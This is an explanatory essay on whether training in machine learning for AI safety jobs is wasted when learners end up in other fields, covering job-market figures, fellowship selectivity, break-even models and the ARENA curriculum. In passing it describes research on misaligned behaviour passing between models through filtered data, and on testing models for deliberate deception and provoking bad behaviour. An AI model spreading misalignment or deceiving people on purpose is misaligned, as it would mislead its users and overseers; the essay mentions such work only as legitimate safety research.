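# Is time spent learning machine learning for AI safety wasted if you end up working in another field?

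## Training for AI safety work and the shortage of junior jobs

AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some of it addresses misuse, such as someone using a chatbot to help build a weapon, and some addresses systems that act in ways their developers never intended. People do this work at AI companies, universities, charities, start-ups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

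Most technical jobs in AI safety require machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. People who want such a job therefore often spend weeks, sometimes years, on upskilling, which means studying or training for a kind of work they do not yet do. Many of them end up in jobs whose main purpose is not AI safety. People often reassure them that they have lost nothing, because the skills are useful across the technology industry. How much it matters whether this is true depends on how much time and money the training takes and how many people finish it without a safety job to go to.

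### What the jobs involve

Technical research is mostly experimental. For example, trainees at the AI company Anthropic studied what the company calls subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student acquired the preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the data was rigorously filtered, but only when teacher and student shared the same base model. Someone on a project like this spends the day writing code, launching training runs, measuring how a model's behaviour has changed and designing control experiments to rule out simpler explanations. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities or look for ways to supervise AI agents. OpenAI lists safety evaluation and "agentic oversight"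 among the priorities of its fellowship.

A research engineer builds the software that such experiments run on. The two jobs overlap. Weronika (2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security postings from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and found that nearly half of those that listed software engineering also listed research skills. Other engineers at the big AI companies turn research ideas into parts of products. They have to make sure, for example, that a change that makes a model refuse harmful requests doesn't also make it worse at coding or at getting facts right. Hiring managers told MATS, a fellowship programme, that this work takes senior engineering skill and that companies mostly fill the posts from their existing staff.

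Policy jobs consist largely of explaining technical matters to non-technical people in meetings, memos and briefs. People in these jobs also need to know which agency can do what, get on with people who disagree with them, and be patient enough to settle for part of what they wanted. Strategy work is less directly connected to government. It involves working out how fast AI is likely to advance, which dangers are plausible and which actions would reduce them.

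In Weronika's data, 43% of postings listed research skills, 24% policy, 21% software engineering and 19% information security, and many listed more than one. So a good share of the jobs the board counts as safety work involve protecting computer systems, which few people expect when they start studying neural networks.

### The routes in

The cheapest route is self-study. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, puts its course materials online and runs a chat group for people studying alone. Participants in its eighth round, in May and June 2026, told ARENA that learning the whole syllabus unsupervised would have taken them about 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five on the course. The 9.6 weeks is an average of guesses by people who had just taken the course and enjoyed it. One participant said the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen" were a bigger benefit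 than the speed, which suggests that some learners would probably never have finished alone.

BlueDot Impact offers short, free online courses in AI safety and AI governance, which students take in groups. Over 10,000 people have taken its courses, including those in biosecurity, according to its *About us* page. Getting in is comparatively easy. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts the field's programmes into a grid by readiness and places BlueDot's courses on the "low bar" step, with ARENA one step above and MATS at the top. The grid's author admits that the placements are partly based on intuition.

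ARENA is a full-time bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks, the first of which is optional. On most days, participants work in pairs on programming exercises about reinforcement learning, model testing and how language models work, and they spend the last week on a small research project. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend, so a participant who leaves a job to attend loses about a month's pay.

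In a mentored fellowship, the trainee does research under someone already in the field. MATS offers fellows in its round from 1 June to 20 August 2027 a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing and food. Some fellows in its summer 2026 round could expect an extension of six months or more, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, and applicants don't need a doctorate or earlier machine learning experience, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*. The research centre GovAI runs three-month fellowships for people aiming at policy, in which newcomers carry out a governance project under supervision, according to its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*. Cambridge ERA:AI pays fellows for ten weeks to work on either governance or technical topics.

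A doctorate is by far the longest route, taking three or four years in Britain and usually five or more in the United States. Universities commonly waive technical students' fees and pay them a stipend, though it is well below an engineer's salary. The odds of admission depend on the department. People who pursue a doctorate may still take the shorter programmes as well; of the 26 people who finished ARENA's eighth round, 12 had a doctorate or were working towards one.

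### How many apply, and how many get in

MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort, the largest so far. It made offers to about 120 applicants, a little over 5%, and put about 63 more on a waiting list. These figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application records. The previous cohort drew 1,296 applications, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from the same set of analyses.

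ARENA has also become harder to get into. For its sixth round, in September 2025, it chose 31 people from about 280 applications, or 11%. Two rounds later, applications had about doubled, to 571, but the number of places had barely changed. ARENA has reported both 30 and 35 as the number selected for that round, so the acceptance rate was 5 or 6%.

Applying takes time too. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on a single MATS application, including the work test, and got no offer. Rejection is also weaker evidence about an applicant's ability than one might expect. *MATS fellow selection* found that, across three cohorts, application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were unrelated to those ratings. The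 comparison covers only admitted fellows, so it cannot show how rejected applicants would have done, but it makes it likely that a fair number of them were as good as people who were admitted.

### How many jobs there are

People who run training programmes estimated that about 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research fellowships in 2026. This overstates the number of new job seekers, because some people do two or three programmes in a row, some return to a degree, and some already have work. For example, six of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth round held offers of full-time safety jobs before the course began.

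Weronika counted 3,654 job postings at 540 organisations between March 2023 and March 2026, or about 1,200 a year, at every level up to director. Her count misses jobs that employers filled privately or advertised elsewhere, and it may include some posts twice. Even allowing generously for these errors, there are more fellows each year than advertised openings, and most of those openings were not for beginners.

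It is hard to say how few AI safety jobs are meant for beginners. The figure in circulation, 6%, comes from *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), published by AIS Hiring Snapshot, a website whose maker is identifiable only by the account name bg820. On 17 June 2026 the site collected 69 openings from the hiring systems of eight organisations. About four were open to early-career applicants, meaning that the title contained a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or that the advertisement asked for at most two years' experience. About 46% had explicitly senior titles.

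AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) counts any "manager" or "lead" as senior and a plain "Research Engineer" as neither senior nor junior. Roughly half the openings therefore have no seniority label, and some of those may go to beginners. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that 24 of the jobs were at one company, Goodfire, and that GovAI and Redwood Research, among others, were missing. The site argues that its figure, if anything, understates how hard entry is because many senior posts are never listed publicly, but counting those posts would lower only the junior share of jobs, not the number of junior jobs. The 6% figure is usable for eight employers on one day but should not be taken to represent the whole field.

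The shortage of junior jobs is probably real, because a source compiled in a different way also points to it. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found few entry-level jobs on its own board and advised beginners to gain experience elsewhere before aiming at most of the roles there. In *Stop applying and get to work* (2025), a job seeker complains that even the posts employers call entry-level are in practice closed to entry-level people.

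### Why employers take so few beginners

Lack of money only partly explains the shortage of junior jobs. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described supervision as the bottleneck. There are too few senior researchers, and each can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops. An organisation may have the funds for another junior but nobody to supervise them. It therefore hires people who need little supervision, and relies heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would use up senior researchers' limited time. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them.

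The interviewees also expected AI to make things harder for juniors. Teams were moving towards AI agents that write whole features of a program. Experienced engineers notice and fix badly designed code from these agents, but junior engineers often accept it and build something that someone later has to rewrite. Within two to five years, the organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks and more people who can judge which research is worth doing. This is a problem for people now in bootcamps, because that judgement usually comes from doing a junior job.

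Teichman presents his findings as impressions, not a quantitative study, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS runs a fellowship, so it has a stake in his argument that fellowships are crucial to hiring because they let employers observe candidates at length. But he also says that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. When a reader asked how well the forecasts in MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, the reply was that MATS had not specifically checked. Teichman's account of supervision is stronger because it concerns what managers were dealing with at the time. It also agrees with BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, where the managers wanted people who could lead work independently from the start.

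Seniority alone is not enough to get a job in AI safety, however. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. An employer reported 670 applications for one position. Most of the professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so they probably had more trouble than is typical. Still, their experience suggests that employers want a track record within AI safety, which years in another occupation do not provide.

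The most encouraging evidence comes from *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), for which Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run organisations in the field. Several said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship can be enough for jobs outside technical research. Employers had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience and Mandarin speakers. The exception for technical research matters here because that is the work people study machine learning to do.

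MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety. But it rejects about 95% of applicants, and many of those it rejects have already studied for months. In *tilmanr's Shortform*, a thread about creating more training programmes, one commenter predicted that trainees who don't find a safety job soon after training will probably lose most of their new skills or leave the field, "nullifying the effort put into training them". The commenter offered no evidence, and people who say the skills are useful everywhere seldom offer much either.

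## What it would mean for the training to be wasted

### Where the reassurance comes from

The idea that machine learning is a safe thing to study goes back at least to *Machine Learning PhDs*, a career review Richard Batty wrote for 80,000 Hours in June 2017. Batty recommended the doctorate mainly as a way to help steer the development of AI, but he also listed "High-earning back-up options" as an advantage. The median machine learning engineer earned $150,000 at the time, and start-ups and hedge funds wanted people with the degree. In its later advice on technical safety careers, 80,000 Hours also said that a machine learning doctorate had "good backup options" in policy, applied AI and well-paid work.

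Batty was more careful than people who now say the skills are useful everywhere. He warned that salaries could fall as more people entered the field, and that a student who dropped out would lose most of the degree's value. He thought a doctorate "probably isn't worth the time cost" for industry jobs outside pure research, where a master's is usually enough. Someone who fails to get a research post is quite likely to end up in one of those jobs, and on Batty's account they could have got there sooner and been no worse off without the doctorate.

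The current review, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, still mentions backup options but says they come "once you're in". This applies to people who already have a job in the field, not to someone who trained and was never hired. The review also advises finding out what a particular job requires before spending hundreds of hours on machine learning.

Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's founders, was blunter on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026. He said that many of these jobs are very competitive, and that people who get no offers should ask what they can do in the next one or two years to learn a useful skill, in a start-up, in government or in a different cause. This is sensible advice, but it recommends a second, paid round of training without claiming that the first has already been useful. On another podcast, SuperDataScience, Todd recommended having a plan A, a plan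 B made up of nearby alternatives, and a plan Z in case everything goes wrong. For most trainees, a machine learning job at an ordinary company would be a plan B. Going back to their old job, which they could have done without any training, is closer to plan Z.

### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the reassurance needs four premises:

1. The skills are general, meaning that they raise a worker's productivity with many employers. A specific skill raises it only in one firm, occupation or field.
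2. Employers outside the field recognise the skills when they hire.
3. Demand for the skills lasts until the learner needs it, and for some time afterwards.
4. What the learner gains is worth at least as much as what the same time and money would otherwise have produced.

If all four premises are true, the learner has lost nothing. The first three alone show only that the training has some residual value, meaning it is still worth something to a person who does not get an AI safety job. The claim that "the skills are useful across the industry" covers at most those three.

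Whether the first premise is true depends on what the person studied. A guest interviewed by 80,000 Hours about safety engineering pointed out that proving theorems in decision theory is completely different work from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. Both count as preparation for AI safety, but there is no reason to expect other employers to want them equally.

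The fourth premise is about opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same time and money. It is demanding because people who can learn machine learning tend to have good alternatives. Batty named software engineering, data science, quantitative trading and founding a company. An engineer who leaves work to study for six months gives up half a year's pay and half a year of engineering experience. Some of the alternatives also teach AI. The main practical advice in 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* is to learn to use AI to solve real problems, which readers can probably do in their current jobs. Someone who would have done this on full pay can't credit a sabbatical with everything they learned about AI during it.

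### Three meanings of "wasted"

People who call training wasted may mean that it turned out to be useless, that it was worth less than the best alternative use of the time, or that taking it was a bad decision given what the learner knew then. The reassurance that the training still has some value answers the first complaint, but it is a much weaker reply to the second.

Suppose a course costs an engineer $60,000 in lost pay and fees, and the skills later bring her an extra $30,000 in a job outside the field. The skills are useful, but she is still $30,000 worse off. A comment quoted in *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* describes a similar real case. The commenter, a former safety researcher, is glad to now have a relaxed, well-paid job doing practical machine learning, but wishes they had given up on AI safety earlier, partly because they suffered so much while trying. A later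 salary doesn't undo that suffering. This is only one person, who may have known machine learning before taking up safety research, but they plainly did not think a good job afterwards was enough to make the time well spent.

The training could be wasted even if the engineer's decision to do it was reasonable, because she didn't know how it would turn out. If she had a good chance of getting a job she valued highly, she was unlucky. But if nearly everyone in her position fails to get such a job, and she could easily have found that out, the decision was poor even if she happened to be hired.

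### A break-even rule

A small model shows how the odds, the costs and the residual value fit together. Let C be the value of the best other use of the time, plus fees. Let S be the value of the outcome if the learner gets a safety job, R the residual value if they don't, and p the chance of success. Training pays in expectation if

pS + (1 − p)R > C.

The left side equals R + p(S − R). So when R is below C, and S is above it, training pays if p is greater than

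(C − R) / (S − R).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that C = 60 and S = 200, in thousands of dollars or any other unit. If the skills are worthless outside the field, R is 0 and the learner needs at least a 60/200 = 30% chance of success. If the learner recovers half the cost, R is 30 and the break-even chance is 30/170, or about 18%. If R is 60 or more, the training is worthwhile whatever the odds. The claim that nothing is lost therefore requires R to be at least as large as C. If R is merely above zero, learners can accept only somewhat longer odds.

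S covers whatever the learner cares about, including any good they expect to do, so two people with the same salary can reasonably reach different answers. If someone puts S at 1,000, the break-even chance is 6% when the residual value, R, is zero and about 3% when R is 30. Few applicants could say whether their chance is nearer 3% or 6%, so the model is little help to them.

The model applies to people who haven't yet decided whether to train. Someone halfway through has already spent part of C, and that part is a sunk cost they can't get back, so they should compare only the remaining cost with what finishing would add. Suppose a learner has spent 45 of the 60, and a run of rejections has cut their chance of success to 10%. If they stop now, their skills are worth 25. Finishing costs another 15 and brings an expected 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 30 = 47, which is 32 after the extra cost, so they should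 carry on. They should do so even though training wouldn't have been worth starting at these odds, since 47 is less than the full cost of 60. If the chance were 5%, finishing would be worth 23.5 after the extra cost, and they should stop.

Saying that the skills will be useful anyway can harm someone who is deciding whether to study for another year, because they may overlook what else they could do with that year. It is kind and harmless to say this to someone who has just left the field.

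### Alice's sabbatical

Dan MacKinlay's *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* describes a more detailed version of the gamble. He imagines Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who uses her savings to take six months off work to prepare and apply for AI safety jobs. Openings arrive at random, and each application has the same chance of leading to an offer. If her savings run out before she gets one, she returns to her old job.

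Call the yearly cost of the sabbatical c, the number of openings per year n, her chance at each one q, and the yearly value to her of a safety job over her present one G. Future benefits count for less than present ones, at a yearly discount rate r, so a gain of G every year is worth G/r in total. A year of searching produces nq offers on average, worth nqG/r, and costs c. Alice breaks even when the two are equal:

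q = cr / (nG).

The rule doesn't depend on the size of her savings. A longer search makes a good gamble better and a bad one worse, but it doesn't change whether the gamble is good.

MacKinlay puts the cost of the six months at $25,000, or $50,000 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 24 suitable openings a year, that the safety job is worth $20,000 a year more to Alice than her present one, and that she discounts the future by a third each year, as she might if she expected AI to upend everything in about three years. Trying is then just worthwhile if each application has about a 3.5% chance of success. At that rate, 12 applications in six months give her roughly a one in three chance of at least one offer, so an attempt that is just worth making fails about two times in three. MacKinlay's main point is that someone who values the job enough can be right to try and still be likely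 to fail.

The model treats applications as independent, which MacKinlay says is optimistic. If Alice's skills don't suit one job, they probably don't suit the next one either, because the jobs are similar. In the extreme case, where all employers judge her the same way, 12 applications give her no better chance than one, and her chance of an offer falls from about a third to 3.5%.

The $25,000 also looks too low, because MacKinlay counts lost pay as part of the cost. He has Alice giving away $18,000 a year, which he calls roughly a tenth of her income, so she must earn about $180,000 and would lose about $90,000 in six months. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, she would then need a 12.5% chance per application, or roughly an 80% chance of at least one offer, so a rational attempt would probably succeed. MacKinlay's point holds only for people who value the safety job at well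 over $20,000 a year more than their present one.

He is also unsure how to count that value. If Alice had not applied, the employer would have hired someone else, so her contribution is only the difference between them. He calculates that when applicants are fairly similar, the expected difference for a successful applicant is about as large as an average applicant's whole contribution, however crowded the field becomes, and that this is too little to make up for Alice's lost income. When a few applicants are far better than the rest, the expected difference grows with the number of applicants, because being hired from a large pool is evidence of being one of those few. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

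A failed attempt has no residual value in this model. Alice returns to her old job, where her six months of study are worth nothing. If the study were worth $10,000 to her in that job, the break-even chance in the $25,000 version would fall from 3.5% to about 2.4% per application. But residual value can be negative. MacKinlay himself calls the assumption that she can return to her old job optimistic "in this economy". If she had to take a worse job that cost her $10,000 overall, the break-even chance would rise to about 4.4%. The usual reassurance leaves out this possible loss, which matters most to people who resign from good jobs.

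The length of the search also matters because of residual value. Each month off work adds to the cost, so if most of what would help Alice in her old job comes from the first weeks of study, a short attempt is a better bet than a long one.

### What different kinds of training cost

Some people spend less than six months, and others spend more. The best-known short case is Daniel Ziegler's. Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, described it in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). In January 2018, Ziegler was a strong software engineer who knew only the basics of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn, and on his advice spent about six full-time weeks on deep reinforcement learning with a housemate.

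They read 20 to 30 papers, spending about an hour and a half on each and another half hour discussing it. More importantly, they programmed a handful of the main algorithms themselves, spending two to ten days on each. They tried each one on very easy problems, then on harder ones such as Atari games, and looked for bugs by checking the code and measuring how the program behaved. They kept working on one algorithm until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's own version. Ziegler then interviewed for the safety team and got the job.

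Olsson's guide gives 200 hours of focused work, on top of the basics, as the minimum for learning to write and debug machine learning programs. It assumes the reader could already pass a software engineering interview at Google. *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering* estimates 16 to 32 months for people studying ten hours a week in their spare time, or roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. It summarises other people's advice and was written by someone who had not yet become a safety engineer.

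| Training | Time | Lost pay for someone earning $180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours | 200 hours | about $17,000 full time, none in the evenings |
| Ziegler's self-study | 6 weeks full time | about $21,000 |
| *Levelling up in AI safety research engineering* | 16 to 32 months part time | none |
| Alice's sabbatical | 6 months | about $90,000 |
| Doctorate | 4 to 6 years | $720,000 to $1,080,000, less the stipend |

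Most people who start a doctorate are not giving up $180,000 a year, so the last figure is too high for a typical student. Evening study isn't free, since it takes time from rest, family or other work. Even so, the costs vary too much for one reassurance to fit everyone. A residual value of $20,000 would roughly cover the cost of Ziegler's six weeks but less than a quarter of the cost of Alice's six months.

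Ziegler's case is also a poor guide to anyone else's odds. He had most of the skills already, and someone on the hiring team had told him which ones were missing. He applied in 2018, and applications to MATS alone have since risen about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, written after an unsuccessful attempt, advises readers to look for a survey with a meaningful sample instead of relying on single stories, including its own.

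Olsson's 2018 guide suggests that readers who can't get a safety job look for research engineering jobs at other industry AI labs, but warns that these are "likely to be more competitive" than jobs on safety teams. The closest alternative to a safety job was therefore probably harder to get at the time. The guide also describes ways to learn machine learning while employed. Engineers at large technology companies can join internal training schemes, and others can ask their manager for a day a week to learn on one of the firm's own projects. Either way they keep their salary, so the skills don't have to be very useful elsewhere for the training to be worthwhile.

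80,000 Hours argues in its current review that a doctorate is not simply a delay, because students can do useful research during it, people in any career spend their first years learning, and it is "relatively easy to drop out" if circumstances change. Dropping out is easy in the sense that nobody will stop you, but Batty warns that people who do it lose most of the degree's value.

Long training can also be wasted if transformative AI arrives before it finishes. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* compares a quick entry into the field with slow study, supposing that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive soon or somewhat later. If it arrives soon, the quick route achieves 5 units of good and slow study achieves 0. If it arrives later, the quick route achieves 2 and slow study achieves 50. Slow study therefore wins on average, by 25 to 3.5. With these invented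 figures, it would win even if the later arrival had only a 10% chance, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that a well-trained person achieves 25 times as much if AI arrives later. The trainee also has to get a job in the field to achieve any of this.

### Finding out whether the work suits you

Training can also be worthwhile if it shows people that they don't want the job. After trying to move into AI safety, deco reported struggling to get excited about reading and writing papers or applying for funding, and concluded that building tools for researchers would suit them better (*deco's quick takes*). Learning this may have kept them from spending years in the wrong job.

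The value of such a discovery depends on when it comes. With the earlier numbers (C = 60, S = 200 and no residual value) and a 25% chance of success, committing to the whole course loses 10 on average. But suppose a first stage, which uses 10 of the 60, shows whether the learner is suited to the work. Half of learners are suited and have a 50% chance of a job, and the other half have no chance. The suited learners go on, spending 50 more for an expected return of 100, and the rest stop. The average result is now a gain of 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15. The course has become worth starting because the unsuited half stop early, although nobody's chances of a job have improved.

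A discovery counts in the training's favour only if it changes what the person does next and they couldn't have made it with less time and effort. 80,000 Hours recommends trying some programming and a little deep learning, talking to people who do the work, and, for many people, taking an ordinary machine learning job as the best test. It also gives a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team: if someone can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, the team is probably interested in interviewing them. That is a lot of work, but much less than a doctorate, and a learner who will hate debugging neural networks will usually know well before the end.

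## Which technical skills are useful in other jobs

### General skills and unusual mixtures

The distinction between general and specific skills comes from Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962). His example of general training was a machinist who learns the trade in the army and can then work for a steel or aircraft company. Completely specific training has no use elsewhere, and the military's training of astronauts was nearly of this kind. Becker treated training between these extremes as the sum of a general part and a specific part, so the usefulness of a machine learning course in other jobs depends on how large each part is.

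Becker also described how the US armed forces lost people whose general training they had paid for. Those who learned skills such as piloting and machine repair were the least likely to re-enlist, because civilian employers paid much more. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the forces.

According to *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report* (Scriven, 2026), one of the two main selection criteria for ARENA, the London bootcamp, is how likely applicants are to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development, "despite teaching skills applicable to both". ARENA would have little reason to screen for this if AI companies had no use for its graduates. This is better evidence that the time isn't wasted than most people offer, because ARENA would probably prefer the skills it teaches to be less transferable.

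Almost any programming skill is general in Becker's sense, because many firms use it. Edward Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, explained why workers can still lose a lot when they change firms. He treated every skill as general but assumed that firms weight them differently. He knew of a small Silicon Valley start-up whose managers needed to understand tax law, economics and the programming language Java. Many firms want one of these skills, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions, so a manager who left would probably find a job that used only some of them.

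With two skills, A and B, Lazear writes a worker's pay at a firm as

λA + (1 − λ)B,

where λ is the weight that the firm puts on skill A. A worker who moves from a firm with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂ loses (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B).

Suppose a safety lab puts a weight of 0.7 on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, and 0.3 on software engineering. An ordinary software company weights them 0.2 and 0.8. One unit of skill at a weight of 1 is worth $1,000 of yearly pay. The three people below have the same total skill.

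| Person | Interpretability | Software engineering | Pay at the lab | Pay at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability specialist | 200 | 100 | 170 | 120 |
| All-rounder | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Software specialist | 100 | 200 | 130 | 180 |

The interpretability specialist loses 50 by leaving the lab, although the company has some use for both skills. The all-rounder loses nothing.

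The weights also affect what people should study. In Lazear's model, a worker should keep learning a skill until the cost of learning a little more equals the skill's average weight across the jobs they might end up in. If p is the chance of ending up at the lab, an extra unit of interpretability is worth 0.2 + 0.5p on average, and an extra unit of software engineering is worth 0.8 − 0.5p. These are equal when p is 60%. When p is 10%, software engineering is worth 0.75, three times as much as interpretability at 0.25.

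This calculation counts only pay and uses invented weights. Lazear also assumes a fixed chance of staying at the first firm, whereas a safety lab is unlikely to hire someone who has studied no safety research. Learners who want a job at a safety lab therefore can't just study what the rest of the industry values most, but they can avoid spending all their time on skills that only those labs want.

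Lazear expected smaller losses in thick markets, where workers can easily find many offers and take the one that best fits their skills. He expected larger losses in new industries, which tend to combine skills in unusual ways. AI safety is a small, new field beside a very large AI industry, so a learner's loss probably depends a good deal on where they live. In London or San Francisco, they may find a company that wants most of what they know, which is less likely in a town with two software employers.

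### What ARENA teaches, week by week

ARENA publishes its exercises, so they can be compared with job descriptions, though the result depends on the job title. In *What 1,000+ Job Descriptions Reveal About the AI Engineer Role in 2026*, a language model sorted 889 advertisements for "AI engineers". About 70% were for building products on top of language models, 28.5% for the infrastructure around them, and fewer than 2% for traditional machine learning. "Machine learning engineers" do more model-building. *Beyond Job Titles* (2026) found that early-career advertisements for that title included developing models, connecting them to software, preparing their data and checking how they behave in use.

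The optional first week of ARENA covers neural networks and PyTorch, a programming library for building and training them. Participants build an image-recognition network from its parts and write an optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's numbers during training. They also rebuild the part of PyTorch that calculates how each number should change. Afterwards they can train a small network and record how the training went.

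Ordinary employers want people who can train models. HKUST's *AI Engineer*, a page on the Hong Kong university's jobs portal that covers 213 advertisements from October 2025 to October 2026, lists preparing data, training models and deploying them among the common duties. But few employers ask AI engineers for PyTorch. In Heavybit's *So You Want to Be an AI Engineer?*, an investment firm's review of job postings, 77% of postings required the programming language Python, while PyTorch and its rival TensorFlow appeared in only 10–16%. Most of these engineers build applications that call a model someone else has trained. PyTorch is more useful to machine learning engineers, but they must also keep models working inside products, and the ARENA course has no chapter on doing so. A former participant's 2025 guide, *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, recommends skipping the exercises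 on training with several processors at once, which are probably the closest the course comes to infrastructure work.

In the second week, participants write a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and train it to produce text. Then they study how existing models work internally. In one exercise they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish true statements from false ones. In other exercises they trace which parts of a model produce a particular answer. The 2025 version had nine days of material for this week, so participants did only some of it.

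Knowing how a transformer works helps anyone who adapts or debugs one. Interpretability has fewer ordinary uses, partly because a probe needs access to a model's internal activity, and an engineer who calls another company's model over the internet usually sees only the text it returns. A company that runs an open model on its own machines could use a probe as a filter that needs little computing power, for example to flag abusive messages, but that is a small part of the market. Some interpretability methods do have uses outside safety. *Beyond Job Titles* analysed its job advertisements with sparse autoencoders, which ARENA teaches as a way of breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. This shows that a labour-market researcher can use the technique, but it doesn't show that employers will pay for it.

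The third week is about reinforcement learning. Participants write a program that learns to estimate how much reward each possible action will bring, then another that changes its behaviour in small steps towards higher reward. They apply the second method to a language model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original writing. According to the former participant's guide, the first method is mostly out of use, but the idea behind it helps in understanding the second. By 2026 ARENA had added training on problems whose answers a program can check.

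Few companies need a program that learns to play simple games, but many want to adapt a language model to their own documents or style, which engineers call fine-tuning. Heavybit found fine-tuning in 29% of AI engineer job postings. Interview Query's *LinkedIn*, an article on the site's fastest-growing skills of 2026, gives reinforcement learning as one example of model tuning. ARENA's newer exercises also use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. The exercises use it to study models that misbehave, but a company can use the same procedure to make a chatbot write in its house style.

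In the fourth week, participants learn to test language models. They choose a behaviour that worries them, use a language model to help write hundreds of test questions, run the test with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect library, and score the results. They also build agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. This week's work is the closest match to ordinary jobs. Employers mentioned agents in 71% of the postings Heavybit reviewed and evaluations in 61%. The payments company Global Payments wanted an engineer to build systems for training, evaluating and deploying models, according to Corvi Careers' *AI mentions in job descriptions* (2026). A second HKUST page, covering 44 advertisements, also mentions building AI testing frameworks and monitoring models after release.

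These percentages measure how often a word appears in advertisements, and companies usually use "evaluation" to mean something more routine than safety researchers do, such as testing whether an insurer's chatbot misquotes a policy rather than whether a model deceives people on purpose. But both kinds of evaluation involve writing realistic questions, deciding what counts as a failure and checking that the automatic grader agrees with a human. *New ARENA material*, which announced the 2026 exercises, describes one in which participants build an "investigator agent", an AI that plays the part of a user and tries to provoke bad behaviour over a long conversation. An insurer could test its chatbot with the same agent by changing the agent's instructions.

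The ARENA course ends with a one-week research project. According to *ARENA 7.0 Call for Applicants* (2025), a participant might take a published method for finding out how a model completes a certain kind of sentence and apply it to another task. The result is unlikely to interest a software company, but being able to get someone else's method to work from a written description is more widely useful. For example, the duties on HKUST's larger page include research on AI techniques.

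### How much participants thought they learned

ARENA asked the 27 people in its sixth round to rate their own skills out of ten before the course and again on the last day. It also asked how long learning the same material on their own would have taken.

| Topic | Rating before | Rating after | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and neural network basics | 5.1 (PyTorch) | 7.1 (PyTorch) | 2.5 |
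| Transformers and interpretability | 3.7 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 | 7.0 | 1.5 |

The estimates add up to about 10.8 weeks, somewhat more than in the next two rounds.

Five weeks of full-time programming probably taught the participants something, but how much is far less certain. Nobody tested them, so the ratings measure confidence as well as skill. Some participants said that learning more had shown them how little they knew at the start, in which case their first ratings were too high and they gained more than the table suggests. When ARENA asked its seventh round about this, roughly equal numbers thought they had at first overestimated, underestimated and correctly judged their skills. In the eighth round, most thought their first ratings were about right, but a sizeable minority thought they had been too low. With only 27 people,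 the difference between a gain of 2.4 points in interpretability and 2.8 in evaluations may also be due to chance.

Even if the ratings were perfectly accurate, they would not cover most of what someone leaving the field wants to know. ARENA did not ask whether participants could do a machine learning job at an ordinary company, and its survey ended on the last day, so it could not measure how much they retained afterward. It also had no comparison group, such as engineers who spent the same five weeks building a language-model product at work.

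The estimates of time saved are less reassuring. Participants thought they could have learned the evaluations material on their own in a week and a half, so the course saved them only about half a week on the skills that best match ordinary job descriptions. It saved them two and a half weeks on transformers and interpretability. Someone mainly interested in ordinary AI jobs could study the evaluations chapter at home and miss little, if they have the discipline.

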